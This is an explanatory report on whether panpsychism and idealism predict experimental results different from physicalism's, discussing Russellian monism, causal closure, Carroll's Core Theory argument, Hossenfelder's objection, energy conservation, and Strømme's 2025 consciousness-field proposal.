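# Do idealism and panpsychism make testable predictions that differ from physicalism?

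## What do physicalists, panpsychists and idealists disagree about?

Physicalism, panpsychism and idealism are rival views in the philosophy of mind about how consciousness fits into the rest of nature. Physicalists hold that everything, including consciousness, is physical or exists wholly in virtue of physical things. Panpsychists hold that consciousness, in very simple forms, is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental and that the physical world exists in virtue of mind. Panpsychists and idealists both treat mind as fundamental, so this report calls their positions "mind-first views." People in all three camps work from the same physics and the same brain scans. Whether they could expect different results from an experiment depends on which version of their view they hold.

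Physicalists, panpsychists and idealists disagree mostly about phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience such as the look of red or the hurt of a pain. *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch, 2023) distinguishes it from functional consciousness, a set of abilities such as reasoning and processing information. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the usual definition of phenomenal consciousness, on which an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. Functional consciousness gives little reason to doubt physicalism, because a mechanism can have these abilities. Felt experience is harder for physicalism to explain. It is also private. Each person has direct access to their own experience but has to infer everyone else's from speech, faces and behaviour. Laboratories have no instrument that records pain itself, though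 they can record a person's report of it.

### The three views in more detail

There are two main kinds of physicalist. Identity theorists think pain is a particular kind of brain activity, while functionalists think it is, roughly, whatever state registers bodily damage and prompts the creature to avoid it, so a robot with the right organisation could be in pain. According to Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?*, slightly more than half of academic philosophers in surveys favour physicalism and about a third are against it. Opponents mainly object that someone could know every physical fact about another person's brain and still not know what that person's experience is like.

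Whether physicalism can be tested depends partly on what counts as "physical". The philosopher Carl Hempel described a dilemma. If the physical is whatever appears in today's physics, physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete and its two main theories, quantum mechanics and relativity, contradict each other. If the physical is whatever will appear in a finished physics, nothing could refute physicalism, since a finished physics might contain souls. Mørch avoids both problems by requiring that the finished physics be roughly continuous with today's and that consciousness not be one of its basic ingredients. On that definition, physicalism would be false if physicists ever had to add an irreducibly mental quantity to their equations.

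Panpsychists think that electrons have experiences far simpler than a human being's, and usually not thoughts or moods. They disagree about how human minds arise. Constitutive panpsychists think a human mind is just many simple experiences in the right arrangement, as a wall is just its bricks. Emergent panpsychists think the simple experiences cause a new mind to exist. The best-known objection to panpsychism is the combination problem, the difficulty of explaining how small experiences could add up to a large one.

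Idealism has a wider range than its reputation suggests. Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, sorts its versions by the size of the minds at the bottom:

- Micro-idealists ground all concrete reality in the experiences of the smallest physical entities, such as quarks and photons. Leibniz, who built the world out of mind-like units he called monads, comes close to this.
- Macro-idealists ground it in the minds of humans and perhaps other animals. Berkeley held something like this before he brought in God. A rock on Mars that nobody has seen then consists in the experiences someone would have on going there.
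- Cosmic idealists ground it in a single mind belonging to the universe or to a deity. Many German and British idealists of the nineteenth century leaned this way, as did the Advaita Vedanta school in India.

Chalmers also distinguishes anti-realist from realist idealism, and this distinction matters more for experiments than his first. Anti-realists hold that for a table to exist is for a table to appear to someone, or for some closely related appearance to occur. Realists hold that the table exists whether or not anyone looks, and that it has exactly the structure physicists describe, but they think that what has this structure is experience. A realist idealist therefore has no reason to expect a thermometer to behave unusually in an empty room.

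Micro-idealism is also a kind of panpsychism. Unlike other kinds, it holds that every fundamental property of a particle is mental. Many panpsychists don't go that far, because they doubt that anything mental could play the role of distance or time. Chalmers sees this difficulty too. Nobody has a clear idea of what experiential relation between two minds could amount to their being a metre apart.

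### What matter does and what it is

Much of the modern case for idealism and panpsychism starts from a claim that many physicalists also accept: physics describes how matter behaves but leaves open what matter is in itself. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) compared physics with arithmetic. The mathematician Giuseppe Peano had derived all of arithmetic from five assumptions about three undefined ideas. Any endless series with a first term and a definite next term after each one satisfies those assumptions, so they fix how the terms relate to each other but not what the terms are. Russell thought that physics, taken by itself, leaves the nature of matter open in much the same way. He concluded that someone who believes that everything real is mental can still call physics true, because mental things could be what satisfies the equations. This bears directly on whether experiments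 could tell the views apart.

The astronomer Arthur Eddington (1928), in *The Nature of the Physical World*, made the same point with an examination question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hill. To solve it, a student replaces the elephant with a mass of two tons, which is a reading on a weighing machine, the hill with an angle of 60 degrees, read off a protractor, and the soft turf with a coefficient of friction. The answer, a time of descent, is a reading on a watch. For Eddington an atom is likewise a "schedule of pointer readings" attached to some unknown background. He argued that he did know the background in one case, his own brain, because the readings an investigator would take from it belong to something he knows from the inside as thought. He proposed that the background everywhere is continuous with the one he knows, and called it "mind-stuff", adding that he did not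 exactly mean mind.

Generalizing from one brain to the whole universe is a big step, and Eddington offered it as a suggestion. Other people who accept the premise about physics don't go that far. Some think the inner nature of matter is unknowable, while others think matter has no inner nature, only structure.

Philosophers have since developed the idea into a position called Russellian monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* describes it as a combination of three claims: physics describes only structure and change within it, further properties underlie that structure, and these properties help explain consciousness. The underlying properties are usually called "quiddities". Panpsychist Russellian monists think quiddities are simple experiences. Others think quiddities are not experiences individually but make up experiences when combined in the right way. There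 are also idealist, neutral and physicalist versions. In the physicalist versions, quiddities are physical properties that instruments do not reveal. Accepting Russellian monism therefore does not settle whether mind is fundamental.

One objection to Russellian monism shows why the view is hard to test. The philosopher Robert Howell supposes that one quiddity underlies negative charge in the actual world, but that a different quiddity could have played the same role. Electrons would still have repelled each other just as they do now, so Howell concludes that quiddities contribute nothing distinctive to physical causation. Some Russellian monists reply that a quiddity is necessarily linked to its effects, so no such swap is possible. Even if they are right, a physicist measuring charge would detect only the repulsion.

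### Causal closure

Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The words "that has a cause" allow for quantum events that may have none. When someone moves a cramped arm, nerve signals travel to the brain, neurons release transmitters, a signal returns and a muscle contracts. According to closure, these physical events are enough to cause the movement. The support comes mainly from physiology, where researchers have found no sign of a non-physical force acting in the body. The physicist Sean Carroll also argues, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, that known physics leaves no room for such a force.

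Physicalists use closure as a premise. If conscious states cause behaviour, behaviour has sufficient physical causes, and behaviour does not have two sufficient causes at once, then conscious states must be physical. Closure also rules out interactionist dualism, the view that mind and matter are both fundamental and that mind causes physical changes.

Russellian monists answer the argument by distinguishing a narrow and a broad form of the closure premise. As Mørch explains, the narrow form requires causes with purely physical properties. Russellian monists reject it because they think a pure structure with nothing to realise it could not exist, let alone cause anything. They accept the broad form, which requires only that the structure of the causes be physical, meaning that the causal relations fall under physical laws. The physiological evidence arguably supports only the broad form.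 On this view, a pain can move an arm because it realises the brain process that moves the arm, and the arm moves exactly as a physicalist would expect.

### Three ways for two views to differ

Interactionist dualists disagree with physicalists about how matter behaves, for example about which neurons fire, where a particle lands or how often a detector clicks. An idealist who thought that a cosmic mind sometimes overrides the laws of physics would also disagree with physicalists about this, but few idealists need to make that claim. In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) describes a cosmos that has mental properties and pursues its own goals, and argues that such a cosmos requires no change to the known laws.

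Views can also agree about all of that but differ over which systems are conscious and what they experience. For example, integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to a system's integrated cause-effect structure, the amount of which is written Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much a system constrains its own past and future states in a way that would be lost if it were cut in two. A system is conscious if it has more Φ than any system that overlaps with it. Brains have a lot of Φ, but a lone proton may have a little, in which case it has a very slight experience. A functionalist would say that the proton has no experience, but would expect it to follow the same path as a proponent of IIT would.

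Two views may also differ in neither respect. Suppose a physicalist and a panpsychist both accept IIT's list of conscious systems, including protons. The physicalist thinks experience is nothing over and above the physical structure, while the panpsychist thinks experience is basic and realises the structure. They agree about every movement of matter and every feeling, and disagree only about which of the two, experience or structure, exists in virtue of the other. Goff (2021), in *What Physicists Get Wrong About Consciousness*, similarly presents panpsychism as a philosophical interpretation of physics rather than a competitor to it.

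Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that data can never distinguish theories that differ about who is conscious unless the theories also differ about matter. Every experimental result, including a spoken report or a button press, has to be stored or transmitted physically. On a hard disk, for example, it is a pattern of magnetised regions. A theory respects closure if it leaves all physical facts as natural science describes them, so two such theories imply the same pattern and therefore the same data. They conclude that closure is an unscientific assumption, since it would make experiments on rival theories of consciousness pointless.

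The argument doesn't need a conclusion that strong. It treats each theory as committed to everything that physics implies about brains, including implications nobody has worked out. Researchers don't have that information, so two theories can still lead them to expect different activity in a brain region that no one has yet scanned. But the argument is still right that no record of any kind will distinguish two theories that agree on every physical fact.

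### When an observation favours one theory

Kleiner and Hartmann call two theories empirically indistinguishable if they allow exactly the same possible results in every experiment to which both apply. For theories that deal in probabilities this is too coarse, because two theories can allow the same results and still disagree about how likely each one is. The likelihood ratio captures the difference. Write E for the evidence and T₁ and T₂ for the theories:

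likelihood ratio = P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)

A person should multiply the odds they gave T₁ against T₂ beforehand by the ratio to get their new odds.

Suppose a volunteer in a scanner looks at a tomato and reports seeing red, while activity rises in a part of the visual cortex that has responded to red before. A physicalist might give this result a probability of 0.95, and a Russellian panpsychist who accepts the same neuroscience would give it the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the result fits panpsychism but is not evidence for it. Someone who favoured physicalism at three to one before the scan should still favour it at three to one afterwards, even after a thousand more scans like it.

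Suppose a mind-first theorist predicts that consciousness will have a specific effect on a delicate apparatus, with a probability of 0.5 that the effect appears in a particular experiment. If physicalism is true, a signal of that size would appear only by chance, with a probability of 0.05. If the signal appears, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.5/0.05, or 10. Someone who had put the odds on the mind-first theory at one to a hundred should now put them at one to ten, a large change that still leaves the theory unlikely. If the signal doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and the odds fall by roughly half. These figures are invented, and a real test would need actual values for them.

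### Some quantum mechanics

Theorists who want mind to affect matter often turn to quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms, light and subatomic particles. It normally gives only probabilities for single events, and physicists still disagree about what happens in a measurement.

In one experiment, a single photon, a particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror that opens two paths to it. The paths meet at a second half-silvered mirror, with detectors A and B beyond it. Between the mirrors, the photon is in a superposition, a state that combines both paths. Each path to a detector has a number called an amplitude, and the amplitudes for the same detector are added together. According to the Born rule, the probability that the photon reaches a detector is the squared size of this total. If each path contributes ½ to detector A, the total is 1 and so is the probability. If the paths contribute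 ½ and −½ to detector B, they cancel, and B never clicks. This adding and cancelling, called interference, is why a superposition is more than ignorance about which path the photon took. A photon that took just one path or the other would set off each detector half the time.

In the textbook theory, as Carroll describes it, an undisturbed quantum state evolves smoothly and predictably. When someone measures it, it collapses, which means it jumps at random to a state with one definite value, with probabilities given by the Born rule. If an instrument records which path the photon took, the interference disappears and the detectors click equally often.

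Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. Some think collapse is a real event with a physical trigger, and others, such as supporters of the many-worlds interpretation, deny that it happens. A few theorists have proposed that consciousness triggers collapse. Mørch points out that this would not make idealism true, because the superposed state exists before any mind interacts with it, and the mind only changes it.

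Interference can also vanish without any collapse, through decoherence. Suppose a passing molecule ends up in one state if the photon is on the left path and in a clearly different state if it is on the right. The two contributions at each detector now go with different states of the molecule, so they no longer add or cancel. Each has to be squared separately, which gives a probability of ¼ + ¼ = ½ at both A and B. The photon and molecule together are still in a superposition, but the detectors alone do not reveal it. Large warm objects such as brains constantly disturb their surroundings, so decoherence in them is extremely fast.

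Someone watching only the two detectors therefore sees the same even split whether the state has collapsed or merely decohered, and the likelihood ratio is 1. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to reverse the photon's interaction with the molecule before the paths meet. Interference then returns and A clicks every time if nothing has collapsed, but A clicks only half the time if the photon has collapsed onto one path. Ten clicks in a row at A would have a probability of 1 without collapse and 1/1,024 with it, a likelihood ratio of 1,024. Physicists can reverse interactions of this kind in small, well-isolated systems, but nobody has done it with a human observer.

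## Do panpsychism and idealism change what physics predicts?

Most panpsychists and idealists accept the equations of physics, so they would expect the same detector clicks in the photon experiment as physicalists. A minority think matter behaves differently where minds are involved. Some of them think this happens when quantum states collapse, and others think it happens in living brains.

### Charge as a feeling

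Coulomb's law gives the force between two small charged objects:

F = k q₁q₂ / r²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them, and k is a constant of about 9 × 10⁹ in standard units. Other laws relate charge to currents, magnetic fields and other quantities. Together these relations make up the role of charge.

A physicalist and a Russellian panpsychist can agree on the whole role of electric charge. Both believe that some property comes in positive and negative amounts, adds up when objects are put together, and produces forces according to Coulomb's law. The physicalist thinks this property is non-mental, while the panpsychist thinks it is a very simple kind of experience, which we can label E.

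Suppose two small spheres, each with a charge of one millionth of a coulomb, hang ten centimetres apart. The physicalist puts the charges and the distance into Coulomb's law and gets a force of about 0.9 newtons. The panpsychist, who thinks charge is E, puts in the same numbers and gets the same force. At twenty centimetres, both predict about 0.22 newtons. Neither calculation depends on the nature of charge, and the same is true of every equation involving mass or spin.

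This holds only if E comes in amounts that add and cancel as charges do, and if every electron has exactly the same amount. A panpsychist who could not think of any experience with that structure would have a philosophical problem, but it would not change any measured force.

The panpsychist could also add a new law. Suppose she claims that E weakens by 1 percent in one of the spheres when the person holding it falls asleep. The force would then drop from 0.90 to 0.89 newtons, which a good instrument could detect. But this prediction comes from the new law, not from the claim that charge is experience. A physicalist could propose a law about sleep and charge without mentioning E.

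### Physical law as the habit of a mind

Idealists can argue the same way by treating the universe as a single mind and the two spheres as parts of its experience. Whenever that experience has the structure physicists call "two like charges ten centimetres apart", it then takes on the structure they call "two spheres accelerating away from each other". To calculate the acceleration, an idealist has to use Coulomb's law, because it is the best available description of what this mind regularly does. In quantum experiments the regularities are only statistical, and the idealist calculates the probabilities with the Born rule, like everyone else.

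In *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?*, Roelofs (2021), a panpsychist, argues that someone holding a spoon could not bend it by thought even if he and the spoon were both forms of one cosmic consciousness. Roelofs's reason is that the cosmic consciousness evidently follows fixed laws, under which spoons bend only when something like a hand applies an ordinary force. Roelofs rejects telepathy and precognition for the same reason.

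Simpson treats the law of motion for particles as expressing a power of the whole cosmos. He also thinks Carroll can't keep mind out of the laws of physics, because either a divine mind imposed them, human minds constructed them, or the cosmos itself has a mind. Physicalists will dispute that list, but a physicist would measure the same force between the spheres whichever option is right.

If an idealist did think that the cosmic mind sometimes overrides the laws of physics, experimenters could look for exceptions, but the idealist would have to say roughly when and where to expect them.

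### Carroll's dilemma

Carroll thinks mind-first theorists are often evasive about whether they want to change physics. His argument against them relies on the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The Standard Model covers all known particles and every known force except gravity. Carroll argues that, given the complete quantum state of a brain, the Core Theory makes a definite prediction about how that state will evolve, apart from the randomness of measurement. He says a mind-first theorist must either accept or reject that prediction.

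Carroll thinks both choices are bad. Rejecting the prediction requires altering an extremely well-tested theory, and accepting it leaves an added mental ingredient that, in his view, does nothing to explain how people behave.

He claims that the Core Theory covers everything in ordinary human life, including brains, but not that it is the final theory of physics. It leaves out dark matter and does not apply near black holes or at the Big Bang. Frank Wilczek, the physicist who named the theory, wrote in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that its equations have passed tests far more accurate and extreme than chemistry or biology requires.

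### Why a new field should already have turned up

Physicists could not tell from Newton's law of gravity where it would fail. It might have failed for fast objects or very weak forces, but it turned out to fail where gravity is strong, and astronomers saw the effect in Mercury's orbit. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists can better tell where the Core Theory might fail because it is an effective field theory, a quantum theory meant to hold up to a stated limit on the energy that particles transfer when they interact. Unknown processes above the limit can affect what happens below it, but mostly by changing constants that physicists have already measured. Any other effects shrink as the ratio of the transferred energy to the limit falls.

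Physicists have tested the Core Theory in colliders up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 electron volts, and the chemical reactions in a body involve less than 100. A reaction at 10 electron volts has one ten-billionth of the collider energy, so the leftover effects should be about one part in ten billion or smaller, assuming the numbers multiplying them are of ordinary size, as physicists usually expect.

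This covers the known fields, but a mind-first theorist might propose a new one through which minds act on neurons. Suppose its particles, call them X, can bounce off electrons. Crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, relates the probability of that process to the probability that an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X. A field strong enough to push on the matter in a brain should therefore also produce new particles in a collider.

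Physicists at CERN ran a sensitive version of this test with the Large Electron-Positron Collider by measuring the Z boson, a short-lived particle that decays into lighter ones. This could reveal X without detecting it directly, because each additional kind of particle the Z can decay into shortens its lifetime, and a shorter lifetime means a wider spread in its measured energy. From the spread, they calculated that the Z decays into 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008. There are three known kinds, so the result rules out another light particle that interacts as strongly as a neutrino does. Neutrinos interact so rarely that, of all those that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one affects an atom in the body. A particle with any influence on thought would have to interact much more than that.

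A particle heavier than about 10¹¹ electron volts might be out of reach of present colliders. It would also have to be rare, or astronomers would have noticed the extra mass. By Carroll's figures, there could be at most about three such particles per litre of space, or about four in a human brain.

The individual particles of a very light field could also interact too weakly for anyone to detect, yet together exert a noticeable force, as happens with gravity. Experimenters have searched for such forces by measuring the pull between objects of different composition. At ranges above a tenth of a millimetre, any new force must be weaker than gravity, which is already negligible between neurons. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but still only about 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism, the force at work in nerve signals.

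This is strong evidence against a new quantum field of the ordinary kind, but weaker evidence against a mental influence that isn't a quantum field. Carroll acknowledges that his argument assumes the world is entirely physical and that effective field theory applies at this level. Colliders also test only a few particles at a time, while a brain contains about 10²⁷.

Carroll describes two ways in which a mental influence could escape these limits. The probability of a quantum outcome could depend on both its amplitude and some mental quantity M. Or the masses and charges of particles could depend on the mental state of the system they belong to, much as charge depended on sleep in the example of the spheres. In both cases, experiments on equipment without a mind would show nothing unusual. Carroll does not rule such theories out, but he wants anyone who proposes one to state what M is, how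 it changes over time and exactly how it enters the equations.

### Hossenfelder's objection

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Electrons don't think* (2019) that particle experiments have already refuted panpsychism. She assumes that anything with an inner life must be able to change, so a conscious electron would need more than one inner state. In quantum theory, the number of particles a collision produces depends on how many variants of the particle exist, even if no instrument can tell the variants apart.

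Carroll makes the same point by imagining electrons that can be "happy" or "sad". Electrons have two spin states. If each electron could also be in either of two moods, a collision would have more ways of producing an electron and a positron, and in the simplest case physicists would count twice as many pairs. The actual counts match electrons that have only the two spin states. The same kind of counting helped physicists confirm that quarks come in three varieties, called colours, that detectors cannot distinguish.

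Hossenfelder considers one possible reply, that electrons might consist of smaller parts that have extra states but are bound together so tightly that nobody has yet separated them. But reaching those states would take far more energy than brain processes have, so the states could not help to explain human consciousness.

Goff replied in the comments under her post and then in *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* (2019). On his view, an electron's charge and spin are its experience, so there are no additional variants to count. He compares physics with an economic model in which one of the symbols stands for labour. That symbol already refers to the work that real people do, so economists don't need to add the work to the model separately. Goff also answers Carroll and other critics in *Putting Consciousness First*, and adds that a very simple mind could have one unchanging experience,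 just as an electron has one unchanging charge. A panpsychist who holds that electrons have changing experiences could tie the changes to something physicists already count, such as a flip of spin.

Hossenfelder replied that renaming spin "consciousness" leaves the Standard Model as it was and does not produce panpsychism. But she told another reader that she had no objection to calling particles conscious if this had no consequences, though she found it silly. Her collision data therefore count against panpsychists who think particles have mental states that vary independently of their physical states, a view Goff does not hold. Her remaining objection to him is that his view is idle, which Carroll has tried to develop into an argument.

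### The zombie argument

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being, and even sincerely insists that it is conscious, but has no experience. Philosophers usually use zombies to argue against physicalism. They say that if such a creature is conceivable, then it is possible, and consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts.

Carroll, in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, turns the argument around, as several philosophers had done before him. He imagines two worlds. P-world consists only of physical stuff. Ψ-world (pronounced "psi-world") is made of consciousness at the bottom. Matter obeys the Core Theory in both, and if the two worlds start out in the same arrangement, everybody does and says the same things. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

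1. In P-world, the Core Theory and the starting arrangement account for every movement, including the movements of a woman's mouth when she says "I am conscious."
2. P-world contains nothing fundamentally mental, so nothing fundamentally mental helps to explain why she says it.
3. The sentence has the same causes in Ψ-world, so fundamental consciousness does not help to explain it there either.
4. Her saying it is therefore no evidence that she lives in Ψ-world, and neither is anything else that people say or write about their inner lives.

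Carroll adds that ordinary consciousness plainly affects behaviour. For example, someone who feels watched acts differently. If the consciousness underlying Ψ-world has no such effects, he says, it isn't what he wanted to explain.

Goff rejects the third step. In Ψ-world, charge moves electrons just as it does in P-world, but charge there is a form of experience, so experience moves the electrons without adding a force alongside charge. According to Goff, all of physics describes what consciousness does, and physicists are like chess players who don't know what their pieces are made of.

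Carroll answers with the example of two coffee cups, one on a wooden table and one on an iron table. The iron holds up its cup, but "because the table is iron" would be a poor explanation of why cups stay on tables, since a wooden table holds up a cup equally well.

Goff seems right about causes. If experience is what charge is, then experience moves electrons, even if something else does the same job in another world. Carroll has shown that nobody could tell from physical behavior which of the two worlds they were in, but not that consciousness has no effects in Ψ-world. The likelihood ratio for anything people say about consciousness is therefore 1, as it was for the volunteer who reported seeing red.

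Roelofs accepts this for everything people can observe together, but thinks each person can make one observation only for themselves, which is that they are conscious. If panpsychism explains human consciousness and physicalism does not, only panpsychism gives a person reason to expect to be conscious. Suppose the probability of being conscious is 1 given panpsychism and 0.5 given physicalism. Someone who notices that they are conscious should then double their odds for panpsychism over physicalism.

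Physicalists will not accept the 0.5. If experience exists in virtue of brain processes, a world with those processes must contain it, so the probability is 1 and the odds don't change. Roelofs's private evidence is therefore only as strong as the prior argument that physicalism leaves experience unexplained. Carroll goes further and says that introspection can't help at all, because a zombie would introspect and reach the same conclusion. Goff thinks people know that they have experiences with more certainty than they know any scientific result, and he could add that a zombie has no experiences to be certain of.

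### Extra laws in brains

Some panpsychists hope to avoid Carroll's dilemma through strong emergence. A property of a complex system is strongly emergent if nobody could predict its effects even with complete knowledge of the system's parts and the laws that govern them. Goff imagines a superintelligence that knows everything about the particles in his brain and uses the Core Theory to predict where they will be a moment later. If brains have strongly emergent powers, some of its predictions will be wrong.

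Goff nevertheless denies that this would modify the Core Theory. He thinks the theory fully describes what particles and fields contribute, but that the brain as a whole would contribute something more. Both contributions together would determine what happens.

Carroll says this cannot work, because the equations of the Core Theory are local. What an electron does depends only on the fields at its location, so it follows the same equations in a rock as in a brain. He accepts that a larger context can matter for parts that have internal structure. Bacteria, for example, change which genes they use when the population around them gets dense, because each bacterium can detect its surroundings. An electron has no internal structure that would let it do this. Brains are also not extreme environments by the standards of particle physics. If someone divided a brain into cubes as wide as the electron's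 Compton wavelength (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres), there would be fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

The dispute over the word "modify" makes little difference to an experimenter, because both men agree that if strong emergence is real, some particles in brains will end up in places the Core Theory does not predict. Carroll's usage is still closer to normal practice, since physicists use the theory to predict where particles will go and would count a wrong prediction against it.

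Nobody can calculate the motion of 10²⁷ particles, so a realistic test would have to be much smaller. It could measure the current through one of the pores that let charged atoms cross a nerve cell's membrane. A pore with a conductance of 20 picosiemens should pass 2 picoamperes at a driving voltage of 100 millivolts. A physiologist could check this in an isolated cell and then in the brain of an awake animal. If the current in the awake brain was reliably 2.1 picoamperes, at the same voltage and temperature and in the same chemical surroundings, then known electrochemistry would be missing something. Matching the chemical surroundings would be hard, because an awake brain is full of signalling molecules that alter pores, and comparing it with an anaesthetised brain adds the anaesthetic. The experimenter would have to rule out these chemical effects before claiming a new law of nature.

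The evidence so far leans against such a law, though Goff is right that the question is empirical and still open. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that if brains had strongly emergent powers, physiologists would probably have found them by now. Goff used to agree, but he now thinks that too little is known about how brains work, and he points out that each pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. That is a fair point about scanners, but physiologists also record from single cells and single pores, and what they find there fits ordinary electrochemistry. Roelofs expects neuroscience to reduce to physics in the end and suspects that the present gaps reflect human limitations.

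Even a clear discovery of a new law in brains would not by itself favour panpsychism. In the early twentieth century, the philosopher C. D. Broad discussed "configurational forces", which would act only among many particles in certain arrangements. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) points out that if such forces had existed, physicists would have investigated them and come to count them among the physical facts. Physicalists could likewise count a new law in brains as physical. A mind-first theorist would need an effect that correlated more closely with a person's experience than with any physical quantity.

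Larger things can also influence smaller ones without new laws of physics. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) argues that engineering and biological variables affect outcomes even at the level of particle physics. For example, an engineer who wires a chip decides where electrons will flow. But once the wiring is in place, each electron can follow the usual equations, and a superintelligence that knew the wiring would predict the outcomes correctly.

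### Energy conservation

Since Leibniz raised the problem in the seventeenth century, philosophers have asked where the energy would come from if minds moved matter. *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism* quotes Jerry Fodor, who said the chief drawback of dualism was that it could not explain how something non-physical affects the physical without violating the conservation of mass, energy and momentum.

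The charged spheres, ten centimetres apart, store about 0.09 joules of electrical energy. If the charge on one fell by 1 percent when its holder dozed off, about 0.0009 joules would disappear. Either something mental would have taken up the missing energy, and the theorist would have to explain how, or energy would not be conserved.

Russellian panpsychism avoids this problem if it leaves the equations of physics unchanged, because those equations conserve energy whatever charge is made of. The problem remains for views on which minds have causal powers of their own. Closer to Truth's *Pitts's Interactionist Dualism* notes that these may include some types of panpsychism.

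Some dualists reply that minds could act on bodies and still conserve energy. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, thinks they have misunderstood the physics. He accepts that energy would not be conserved, at least if quantum mechanics is left aside, and asks whether that is an objection or just a consequence dualists can accept. He relies on Emmy Noether's theorem and its converse. In the theories they cover, energy is conserved if and only if the laws stay the same over time. A mind that pushed on neurons at some moments and not at others would make the laws in that spot vary over time. Energy would then not be conserved there, but it would still be conserved elsewhere, because conservation holds or fails separately in each place. Someone who insists that energy must be conserved in brains is therefore assuming that no mind acts on them, which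 is what the dualist denies.

This reply works against the claim that conservation of energy proves minds cannot act on matter. It is weaker against the claim that conservation is evidence they don't, because energy has been conserved everywhere physicists have checked carefully, which makes an exception in the brain less likely, though not impossible.

Checking brains directly would be difficult. Moving a million singly charged atoms through a tenth of a volt takes about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, while a whole brain uses about 20 joules every second. No measurement of a brain's total heat could reveal a discrepancy that small, so experimenters would have to account for the energy of a single cell or pore.

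A perfect energy balance would not rule out every mental influence. A configurational force could conserve energy, as gravity does, if it depended only on how the particles were arranged and followed the same rule at all times. Energy would also balance if a mind only changed the probabilities of two quantum outcomes with equal energy, and experimenters would then have to look for its influence in how often each outcome occurred.

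## What must a mind-first theory specify before an experiment can test it?

Carroll asked anyone who thinks a mental quantity alters quantum probabilities to supply the equations for it. An experimenter needs a little more than that. Suppose a theorist thinks people can draw a photon to detector A just by wanting it to go there, in a setup where quantum theory gives detectors A and B equal chances. A physicist who was considering the experiment would want five things from her:

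1. A measurable stand-in for the mental variable. No instrument measures wanting, so she has to name something an experimenter can record, such as a button the volunteer holds down while trying.
2. A law linking the mental variable to something physical. She might propose that the probability of A is ½ + δ while the volunteer is trying and ½ otherwise.
3. An expected size of effect, which here means a value for δ.
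4. A prediction that differs from the rival theory's. Physicalists who accept quantum theory expect ½ whatever the volunteer is doing, so any δ other than zero will do.
5. A stated consequence of a null result. She should say in advance how many photons are enough, and what she will give up if they divide evenly.

The smaller the effect, the longer the experiment takes. After n photons, the fraction reaching A typically differs from its expected value by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. For δ to be three times this, n has to be (1.5/δ)². A δ of 0.01 takes 22,500 photons, and a δ of 0.0001 takes 225 million.

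Specifying δ in advance also determines how much anyone can learn from a null result. Suppose the theorist commits herself to a δ of 0.01, and the physicist counts 90,000 photons, which makes the standard error about 0.0017. They count the result as null if the fraction reaching A is within two standard errors of ½. Quantum theory gives a null result a probability of about 0.95. On her theory the fraction should be six standard errors above ½, so a null result has a probability of only about 0.00003. The likelihood ratio is about 1/30,000, so a null result would be strong evidence against her theory. But if she is free to say afterwards that δ might be 0.00001, a null result is about as probable on her theory as on quantum theory. The ratio is then about 1, and the result gives no reason to prefer either theory.

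Good theories sometimes leave a number open. Physicists did not know the mass of the Higgs boson before they found it in 2012. But for each possible mass, they could calculate how often a collider would produce the particle and what it would decay into, so they knew what to look for and could rule out ranges of masses. A mind-first theorist who can't supply δ could do the same by working out what would follow from each possible value.

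### Strømme's consciousness field

Maria Strømme is a professor of materials science at Uppsala University in Sweden and works mainly on nanotechnology. In November 2025 the journal *AIP Advances* published her theory that space, time and matter all arose from consciousness, which makes her a cosmic idealist in Chalmers's terms. *Universal Consciousness as Foundational Field* (Strømme, 2025) treats consciousness as a field, written as Φ but unrelated to Tononi's measure of the same name. She borrows three principles from the Canadian mystic Sydney Banks: a universal mind that drives creation, a universal consciousness that is the capacity for awareness, and a universal thought that gives form to the formless.

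On her account, the field began in a superposition of every possible configuration of reality. In the notation of forumNordic's *Universal Consciousness as a Foundational Field*, an unsigned summary of the article, this is a sum of the following kind:

|Φ₀⟩ = c₁|Φ₁⟩ + c₂|Φ₂⟩ + c₃|Φ₃⟩ + …

Each |Φₖ⟩ is a structured state, such as a space-time or an individual awareness, and |cₖ|² is its probability. Universal thought then collapses the superposition. The formula is the usual way to write a superposition, and it could equally describe a quantum die with six states, each with a probability of 1/6. A physicist can list the die's states and knows their probabilities, but for the universe before the Big Bang she would have to get both from the theory.

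The university's press release, Uppsala University's *Consciousness as the foundation* (2025), promised several testable predictions in physics, neuroscience and cosmology. The Debrief's *New Study Claims “Universal Consciousness” Existed Before the Big Bang* describes four main ones:

- Conscious intention could create subtle patterns in the quantum fluctuations of empty space.
- Meditation or focused attention could synchronise the brain activity of different people, or the faint light that living cells give off.
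- Events that stir emotions around the world could leave statistical traces in the output of random number generators.
- Consciousness in the early universe could have left faint imprints in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

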